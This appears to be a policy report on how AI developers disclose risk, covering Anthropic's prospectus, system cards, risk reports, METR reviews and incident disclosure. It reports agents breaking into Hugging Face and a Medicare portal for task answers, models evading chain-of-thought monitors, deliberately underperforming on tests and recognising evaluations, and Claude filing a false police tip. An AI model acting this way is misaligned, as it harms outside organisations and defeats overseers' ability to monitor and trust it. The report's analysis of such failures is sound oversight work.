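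Some Anthropic staff have been less reserved. Jacob Coxon, who had joined the company earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, warned when he resigned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The State of AI reported that he told the Wall Street Journal the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Evan Hubinger then gave his estimate of more than 10% within the decade. Coxon's resignation is evidence of what one well-informed employee believed, and Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, but both are clearer than a statement that "concerns have been raised".

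That phrase also omits the fact that the company's chief executive is among the people who have raised them. Dario Amodei has put the chance of disaster at up to 25%, and he has to sign the registration statement. A reader who saw only the phrase might imagine a few worried researchers.

Anthropic had reasonable grounds for leaving out his 25% estimate. It rests on judgement rather than measurement, investors could already find it in the press, and including it would have created legal difficulties. In its 2015 Omnicare decision, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. If Anthropic had included the estimate, it might have had to explain where the figure came from, and that explanation would be more useful to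 the public than the figure itself.

Amodei was firmer on the day the shares began trading, when he promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The two are consistent if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would take enough time over each model. Courts often treat such broad assurances as too vague for investors to rely on, so the promise may be hard to enforce.

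### How candid the prospectus is

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning", and The New York Times' *A Human Reads the Anthropic I.P.O. Filing* (2026) describes it as "unparalleled in its willingness to discuss existential risk". Byron Deeter, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, praised the company for raising these dangers much earlier than usual. Mowshowitz disagrees, saying that Anthropic mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice", treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

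Much of the disagreement between Mills and Mowshowitz comes from comparing Anthropic's filing with different things. Mills compares it with other companies' prospectuses, and by that standard it clearly stands out. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic for years, compares it with what its leaders say elsewhere. He is right to criticize the central sentence, which attributes the concerns to unnamed people and the danger to "sufficiently advanced AI systems" without mentioning Claude. His criticism is less convincing on smaller dangers, because Anthropic names its own models when it discusses weapons and break-ins, and admits that its safeguards have failed.

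So Anthropic is most candid in the filing about dangers for which it has evidence that an investor could later use in court. This doesn't apply to extinction, because there would be no such evidence and investors would not survive to sue.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. According to the AP report in KSAT, its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%, compared with 28% for Anthropic. Those 38 pages also had to cover the risks of launching rockets. A short section can still contain a grave warning, but Mills writes that Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in a prospectus. If so, SpaceX gave investors a milder warning about AI than its chief executive, Elon Musk, gave jurors when he said that it "could kill us all".

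OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) predicts that it will explore a listing as early as 2027. Its lawyers can now work from Anthropic's filing and may copy its wording, in which case readers could learn little about the companies' differences from similar passages. But if OpenAI leaves out a danger that Anthropic included, it will have to be ready to explain why. Readers should compare OpenAI's prospectus with Sam Altman's public statements, and check whether it describes the break-in at Hugging Face as an actual event rather than a hypothetical risk.

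### Proposals for better disclosure

Some reformers want to adapt investor disclosure to cover harm to people who aren't investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that the filing contains little about risks to the rest of the population. He notes that the original prospectus grew out of the railway manias, and calls for a second one, for AI.

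The economist Ilan Strauss and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly lead the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council. They want AI companies to report standardised information about how they operate their systems, much as accounting standards make companies report profits in a comparable way. O'Reilly argued in his 2023 essay *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* that regulators should start with the measurements developers already use to manage their own products. For example, each company might report how often its models help with fraud, using the same definition and period. Readers could then compare companies and see whether a problem was getting worse.

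This would fix the vagueness that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found, and it would take developers relatively little work, because they already collect many of the numbers. But if the standard lets each company choose its own definitions, the figures will look comparable when they aren't. A developer might also look worse because it searches harder for misuse. Auditors would need access to the underlying records to catch either problem.

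Using securities law for this purpose has further limits. Most of its disclosure duties apply only to companies that sell shares to the public, so Anthropic didn't have to issue a prospectus in 2025, however dangerous its systems were. The SEC's staff are mainly experts in finance. Its disclosure rules can also be fragile. It adopted rules requiring companies to disclose more about climate change in March 2024, suspended them within weeks when opponents sued, and stopped defending them in court a year later.

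Standardised numbers would work best for fraud, self-harm and break-ins, which happen often enough to count. For extinction, a company could only publish a forecast and the reasoning behind it. Investors have little financial use for that forecast, so a legislature that wants it will probably have to require it under a law meant to protect the public rather than investors.

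## How system cards and risk reports reach their conclusions

In a system card or risk report, the developer has to reason from test results to a conclusion, which gives outsiders reasoning to check. A prospectus can say that a disaster "could" happen without arguing how likely it is. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months.

The reasoning usually has seven steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the verdict wrong.

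| Step | What an outsider needs to see | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how harm could happen | Who or what causes it, and by what route | The real danger takes a route nobody considered |
| Choose tests | Sample tasks, and the score that would count as dangerous | The tests are too easy, or measure something else |
| Draw out the model's full ability | The version tested, its tools and its number of attempts | A determined user gets more out of the model than the testers did |
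| Compare the result with a threshold | The exact wording, any recent changes, and who decided | The company rewords the threshold or reads it generously |
| Add safeguards | What they cover, and how often they fail under attack | Some of the model's use bypasses them |
| Estimate residual risk | The probabilities, and the assumptions behind them | One false assumption undermines several estimates |
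| State a verdict | A defined scale, and what would change the rating | Readers understand "low" differently |

### From a threat to a test

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic describes eight ways a misaligned model with access to powerful tools could raise the risk of a catastrophe. For example, it might deliberately do poor safety research, hide flaws in code for later models to exploit, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. Anthropic argues that these eight cover the danger well enough. Outsiders can challenge that argument by looking for one the report missed. Challenging the company would be much harder if it had only announced that its models were safe.

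The tests should then show whether a model could take one of these routes, but many of the tests are now too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of "low" for the danger that models automate research, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests were no longer very informative. Zvi Mowshowitz had already complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the company's autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that it was "going on vibes". Once a model passes every task in a test, the test can't support the claim that the model lacks the ability. The argument then depends on staff judgement, so readers need to know whose judgement it was and how the company collected it.

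Readers also need to know which test results could have changed a developer's conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, makes this easier to see by listing the tests that informed the company's decision on each danger threshold separately from "additional informational assessments".

Testers must also get the model's best performance out of it, which researchers call elicitation. They may give the model software tools, let it try many times, or use a version trained less to refuse harmful requests. If they do too little, they can underestimate the model's abilities. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose how often to take a harmful action so as to do the most damage without being caught. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic conceded that it had not drawn out the model's full ability and was therefore less confident in the result.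 Mowshowitz would assume that later models can do this whatever they score, because a model trying to deceive its testers would have a reason to fail the test.

### Whether a model has crossed the threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1, the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5.5 performed much like Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already placed below CB-2, and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 there. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes as the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use.

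Anthropic had reworded CB-2 a month earlier. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that the old threshold covered models that significantly help attackers, while the new one covers only models that can stand in for scarce human experts. A model that made a skilled weapons team much faster without replacing any of its members could meet the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic disclosed the change, but the new threshold is harder to meet, which matters when comparing the Opus 5.5 verdict with those from before August.

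OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra crossed the company's highest threshold, Critical, for skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that, based on recent tests and experts' assessments, the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, explains that the rating means Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra found such flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

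It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A working exploit is strong evidence of skill, and other experts can examine it. If a model fails to design a new weapon, it may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or it may have deliberately underperformed. The conclusion that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 therefore needs more supporting evidence than the conclusion that Astra is at Critical.

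A yes-or-no verdict also does not show how close the model is to the threshold. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Six weeks later, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress. Both statements may be true, but someone who read only the card would not have known to expect the warning.

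### Safeguards and the risk that remains

After rating Astra as Critical, OpenAI had to argue that its protections were strong enough. It said in *Path to Astra* that it would at first offer the most advanced cyber abilities only to a group of testers. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also isolated Astra more strictly inside the company, made the model harder to trick into helping criminals, and monitored its use of tools. Inside the company, OpenAI also monitors Astra's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts.

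The overview also reports a weakness in the monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It stresses that most of the evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring.

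This weakness also affects the evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of its coding agent, Codex, and Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. If the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, some of that drop could be because Astra reveals less in its reasoning. OpenAI could settle this by reporting how many flags came from the model's actions and how many from its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has sections on tests by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These tests are useful because the testers don't work for OpenAI.

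Safeguards can also fail because they were never switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the programs that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on a channel where contractors gave feedback on Claude's answers. iXBT adds that an internal setting had also turned off the logs, so monitoring could not reveal the problem. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use.

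Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* while the gap was still open, and had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Its estimate of residual risk therefore assumed a protection that was missing from 133 million conversations. The estimate would have been wrong even if the filters were excellent, so a developer needs to disclose both how well each safeguard works and how much of its models' use the safeguard covers. Anthropic said that discovering the gap made it think other unknown problems were more likely.

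### What "low" means

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, it rated the risk from misalignment "very low". Three weeks later, its August *Risk Report* raised the rating to "low", and Anthropic kept that rating for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 may still be no more dangerous than Opus 5, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it achieved the best scores of any model so far on an automated test of alignment across thousands of simulated scenarios.

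The rating rose because Anthropic had become less sure of its argument. One reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment is unlikely to arise and go unnoticed unless someone deliberately trains a model that way. The August report concentrated on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It covered the period up to 15 July, more than two months before the release of Opus 5.5, and Anthropic then applied its conclusion to Opus 5.5.

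Anthropic had reasoned similarly about earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 argued that the model was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 argued from Fable 5's "very low" rating and the absence of new worrying behaviour. Relying on an earlier model's assessment saves work and is reasonable for capabilities, since a weaker model can usually do less damage, but it is less reliable for misalignment, because a weaker model can have worse aims. Each card therefore needs its own evidence about the new model's behaviour, and readers should check whether the earlier model's assessment has since changed.

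In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic gives no probability for "low" and refers readers to the August report. The report treats risk as expected harm, which for each kind of misalignment is roughly

chance that it exists × harm it would do × chance that safeguards fail

Anthropic rates these factors in words. It considers severe, undetected misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely", but thinks Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. Its overall conclusion therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being unlikely in the first place.

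Two readers can accept all these words and still estimate very different risks. Suppose both agree that such a model would have a 50% chance of attempting something catastrophic. One takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and thinks safeguards would fail 25% of the time, so the risk is 1% × 50% × 25%, or about 0.13%. The other takes it to mean 5% and thinks safeguards would fail 45% of the time, so the risk is about 1.1%, nine times as high.

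American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when they wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Although they had all agreed to the sentence, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The factors also share the assumption that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. This is the first claim in the August report. If it is false, Anthropic has less reason to trust its alignment tests or to expect its monitors to catch an attempt, so several factors rise at once. Readers therefore need an estimate of the risk if it is false.

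Anthropic's wording does show the direction of change. In February, its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 called the risk "very low but not negligible". By July, the company described the risk from Opus 5 as very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*. In August, it raised the rating to "low". Readers can't tell from these terms whether the risk rose by a tenth or became ten times as large.

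OpenAI's safety overview for Astra gives a capability level, Critical, and then mostly compares the model with Sol. It doesn't call Astra's overall risk "low". Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must also decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is again a judgement without a number. The comparisons with Sol are based on measurements, but if Sol's risk is undisclosed or poorly understood, half of it could still be large. If Astra misbehaves half as often per task as Sol and people give it three times as many tasks, the number of incidents will rise by 50%.

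Comparisons also depend on which version of a test the developer used. OpenAI (2026) noted in the card's change log that it had updated some of the alignment tests by 22 September and put Astra's new results in an appendix. Anyone comparing Astra with a later model should use the same version of the tests for both.

### What a clean test record proves

Developers often report that a model never did something dangerous in testing. Suppose it does so at a true rate of p, and testers run n independent tests. The chance that they see no failures is

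(1 − p)^n

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, they set this equal to 0.05. When n is large, the answer is approximately

p = 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 54,000 | about 0.0056% | about 56 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

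The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 1,000 clean tests alone can't rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses. That many failures would be tolerable if they were rude answers, but not if they were usable recipes for a nerve agent. A single failure in the 1,000 tests would raise the upper bound to nearly 0.5%.

The number of independent tests is often smaller than it looks. If testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one ten times, a model that behaves well in one version will probably behave well in the other nine. In the worst case, the 1,000 tests count as only 100, and the bound is 3%. Mowshowitz reports that, for Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI model search a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance. Some transcripts came from unfinished versions of Opus 4.6, so fewer than 1,000 came from the released version. The AI model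 doing the search could also have missed some cases.

The bound is even less useful for estimating misuse by criminals. It holds only if the tests resemble a random sample of real use, but a criminal keeps looking for the rare request that works and then repeats it. Readers learn more about deliberate misuse from how long skilled attackers took to get past the safeguards and what they then obtained.

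### When a model recognises the test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness can break this assumption. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in them, but behaves as it would in real use when it doesn't realise it is being tested. Only about 100 of 1,000 clean tests are then informative. If r is the share of tests that it recognises, the upper bound becomes

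3 / (n × (1 − r))

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure but recognises 90% of them as tests, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate in real use is then about 3% instead of 0.3%, which allows 30,000 failures in a million uses instead of 3,000. If the model recognises every test, even a million clean results give no bound. A company could therefore publish all its results accurately and still give readers a false impression.

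Developers don't know how often models suspect they are being tested. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit. But a model can notice a test without saying so, so Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion. In some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more, which is evidence that awareness can improve test results. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic says its verdict on misalignment is limited by the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

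More realistic tests partly address the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI based its 54,000-task simulation on work its staff had given Codex, and such tasks should be harder to recognise as tests than invented emergencies. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on longer tasks and on scenarios modelled on real incidents, though it says its alignment tests still have limits. A model may still notice small differences between a simulation and real use. Developers should therefore report how often a model appeared to recognise each kind of test, how they checked for this, and whether its behaviour changed when it did. They should also compare test results with what monitors find after release.

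### METR's review of Anthropic's reasoning

Few outsiders have checked one of these arguments as closely as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was a "very low" risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were already saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

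The most important question was whether modest improvements to the software around Opus 4.6 could, within three months, make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was 0.1% would both have chosen that answer. METR concluded that a unanimous result could mean anything from 0% to 50%, which is far too wide a range to support "very low".

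Five of the sixteen participants had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and wrote in its report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but noted that the company had followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. The survey also had a table of questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see", and this wording may have encouraged reassuring answers.

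METR questioned two other steps. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other field, and METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. Anthropic ruled out only full automation, and METR objected that progress could still become dangerously fast if a model did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Much of the reassuring evidence appeared after Anthropic had released the model and published its verdict, so although Anthropic seems to have been right, it had not shown this when it made the decision.

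METR had good access for an outside reviewer. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of research, and METR staff could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. METR had also obtained an unredacted report for its March 2026 review of the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. However, it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review of automated research or removed sensitive passages from it, but did neither. METR sent Anthropic the original review and a second version that took account of expected corrections. It recommends the original because that version describes the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

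METR had less access when it reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again had the right to veto the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect future reviews to have different terms because Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators more access.

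Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, had it review the August report, and published the review. According to iXBT, the review described the report as mostly candid but one section as more reassuring than the full record allowed, and it criticized Anthropic for leaving out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. Such a review can expose omissions, but it can't do much to show that Mythos 5 itself is trustworthy.

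### Whether safety frameworks imply too much confidence

METR questioned the evidence for one verdict, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had challenged the whole method in April 2025 in the essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. A company that plans to keep building until its tests show danger is assuming that it can identify the dangerous abilities in advance, detect them in time and have working safeguards ready. MIRI argued that nobody understands AI well enough to be so confident, and that developers would need much stronger evidence than they have if the first serious mistake could be irreversible.

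The developers' best answer is that they can show a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe without fully understanding it. They can test each model before the next one is much stronger. When results are unclear, they can assume the worst, as Anthropic did when it gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them, and as OpenAI did when it tightened controls on Astra before confirming the Critical rating. They can also argue that putting their reasoning in writing lets critics such as METR find the mistakes in it.

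This answer was fairly convincing for weaker models, and METR accepted a version of it for Opus 4.6, but it becomes less convincing as models improve. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is too weak to carry out a serious cyberattack, so its case depends on the model's alignment and on safeguards, including monitoring that has become less reliable. In its August report, Anthropic concedes that its models may be better at evading oversight than it believes and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow. These are largely MIRI's reasons for doubt. They don't show that "low" is wrong, but Anthropic would need to explain how large the risk could be if these doubts are justified.

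### A standard for reporting tests

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025, deals with a narrower problem. It tells developers what to publish about their chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can judge them. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template. The standard covers six subjects:

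- **Relevance to the threat.** The developer says which ability the test measures, how that ability could lead to harm, and what score would cause concern. It also gives a sample question.
- **How the test works.** Readers learn the number and type of questions, who wrote them, and how people or AI models graded the answers.
- **Elicitation.** The developer identifies the version of the model and explains what it did to get the best performance, including whether safeguards were active.
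- **The model's results.** These include the uncertainty around each score and the number of runs.
- **Comparison with people.** The developer says who took the same test, how skilled they were, and how they did. If nobody did, it explains why.
- **Interpretation.** The developer explains how the results led to its conclusion and what would have led to the opposite one. It also reports how much time staff had to consider the results and whether they disagreed.

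Developers could report much of this with little effort, because their staff already have the information. It would also be of little use to an attacker, since knowing how many questions a test contains doesn't help anyone make a weapon. A sample question could help, but the developer can choose a harmless one. A company can follow STREAM perfectly and still use poor tests, although readers would be more likely to notice. Following the standard also can't show whether a model deliberately underperformed.

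The requirement about the opposite conclusion is the most useful one to apply to Opus 5.5. Anthropic says the model's weaknesses kept it below CB-2. Readers should be able to find out what those weaknesses were, how many a later model would have to overcome before Anthropic changed its verdict, and how experts in the field performed on the same tasks.

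## Disclosure of incidents and of AI used inside the company

Developers use system cards and risk reports to predict what a model might do. When something goes wrong, outsiders can check whether the developer named the right danger beforehand. They can also see how quickly the developer tells the people affected, which test scores cannot show.

The broad warnings turned out to be right, but they would have prepared few of the victims. OpenAI had warned of cyberattacks as early as the GPT-4 system card. Developers' essays, however, mostly describe criminals who misuse a model, or a future superintelligence that nobody can control. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers while looking for answers to tasks OpenAI had set them. One task was to research public medical spending. A civil servant running a health statistics website could have read the essays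 without suspecting that the site was at risk.

### Who knew, and when

Four dates show where the time went in each case. Blank cells are unknown.

| Incident | Happened | Company learned | Company told those affected | Public heard | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI followed on 21 July |
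| OpenAI's agent at Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | | | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Claude on government and other websites | | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police for one case, Anthropic for the rest |
| Meta's agents | | | | By 24 September | |
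| Google's Gemini | | | | By 24 September | The press; Google then confirmed it |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its systems before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had entered the systems, but the company did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI got in touch as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, an alert on 19 July led its staff to discover on 20 July that the agent was OpenAI's. They told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after. OpenAI was quick to disclose the incident once it knew, but it noticed nothing until six days after the break-in ended, when Hugging Face had already announced it.

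Disclosure went much worse in the Medicare case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI found the breach by searching billions of old training and test runs, and had recorded it by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. It then waited at least 29 more days before telling anyone in Australia. It sent the email to a public inbox for security tips, where staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not see it for almost 36 hours.

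Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). OpenAI caused most of the delay, but his office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email, and the public did not hear until 14 days after it. In the tabled messages, government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The damage seems to have been small, because the portal held statistics on healthcare use rather than patients' records.

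OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the agency might not have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and spends over $500,000 a day searching for more. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found nothing similar on Australian government sites.

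Like counts of misuse, counts of disclosed incidents make a developer that searches harder look worse. The nearly empty rows for Meta and Google could mean that these companies had fewer incidents, searched less hard or published less about what they found. Readers can tell these explanations apart only if each company says what it searched, how, and over what period.

### How the first explanations held up

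In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models were "hyperfocused" on solving a cybersecurity test and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. It described its findings as preliminary, which was fair. A week later it added that the models had also used other people's exposed login details on four accounts at four other services, and on a few more during other tests. It had first called the more capable of the two models involved a "pre-release model", but now described it as a research prototype that it had never meant to release.

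Other AI executives soon demanded more detail, and OpenAI promised a report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report appeared in August, 36 days after the first statement. The July account had begun with the July test, but the report went back to May, when an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

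The explanation of the models' behaviour changed too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the behaviour misaligned and attributes it partly to training that had rewarded similar cheating and partly to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. This explanation is much more useful to other developers than the word "hyperfocused", because they can check their own tests for impossible tasks.

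METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period starts after the missed warnings and ends before OpenAI noticed the break-in. Outsiders could therefore check what the agents did, but the account of what OpenAI's staff missed comes from OpenAI. That account is more credible because it is unflattering, but it may be incomplete.

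Anthropic first blamed its models' break-ins on its own misconfigured tests. In July, it disclosed that these tests had let three of its models into three real organisations, Anadolu Agency reported. The company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, as Calvin noted in the complaints that thezvi reproduces. Amodei's admission that Anthropic could have done better also applies to this letter.

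A misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a stranger's computer, but not why it broke in. OpenAI's test environment also had faults, but the Hugging Face records show that one agent called attacking Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and continued in order to get the solution. A better-configured test would have stopped that agent without making it more trustworthy.

Anthropic may still be right that its models had no hidden aims, as it later told investors. A model can break into a system just to finish its task. That is also misalignment, but the letter to Congress listed only two possibilities, a faulty test or bad goals.

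### Whether the reasons for delay are good ones

Kwon told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI had waited to speak to those affected because "we wanted to understand more of the facts." Investigations do take time, and OpenAI and Hugging Face established that they were looking at the same attack only when they compared stolen login details. A company that reports every suspicion will also raise false alarms, and the people who receive its reports may stop reading them.

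But a company can tell a victim that something has happened before it knows exactly what, and correct the details later. Kwon apologised, called the response "not good enough", and said OpenAI would now notify those affected even when it didn't fully understand the situation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* and KBC. OpenAI had just told the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. It caught that one through live monitoring but found the Medicare breach in old records, so the faster notice is partly due to better detection as well as the new rule.

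Kwon also said that staff had seen the Medicare breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical staff. That explains why they chose that inbox, but not why a month passed before anyone wrote to it.

Security is a stronger reason for silence, but only towards the public. Publishing a software flaw before its maker has fixed it helps attackers. OpenAI followed normal practice on 6 July when it privately told JFrog about a flaw in a JFrog program that OpenAI's agents had exploited. In the Medicare case, the same reasoning was grounds for telling the portal's owner quickly. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a weakness, which had apparently been open since June. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before the owner did.

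Some victims ask not to be named. Anthropic's October report named none of the outside organisations, partly at their request, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. A small firm may reasonably fear embarrassment or more attacks. Anthropic could still describe what happened without naming anyone, and for one case it did. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent police a tip about a homicide, falsely claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area".

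Anthropic wrote that the cases of this kind it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It may be right, but a false witness statement can waste detectives' time, and the police can better judge how much. This is another reason to tell those affected early. On the day of the report, the White House said it now required AI companies to do so.

### AI that never reaches the public

A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. An unreleased model without the usual safeguards also broke into the Medicare portal. System cards normally accompany a release, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one.

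Even a model that gets a card may already have been in use for months, as Anthropic's Mythos models were before their general release in June. Anthropic voluntarily published test results for Mythos well before then. Otherwise, outsiders would have learned about the model much later.

The tests in a card may also cover a safer product than the one used inside the company. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same cybersecurity test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. If the rate is 1 in 10,000 under those conditions, it could be above 1 in 100 in a bare research environment. A card that gave only the lower figure would be accurate but badly misleading about the risk inside OpenAI.

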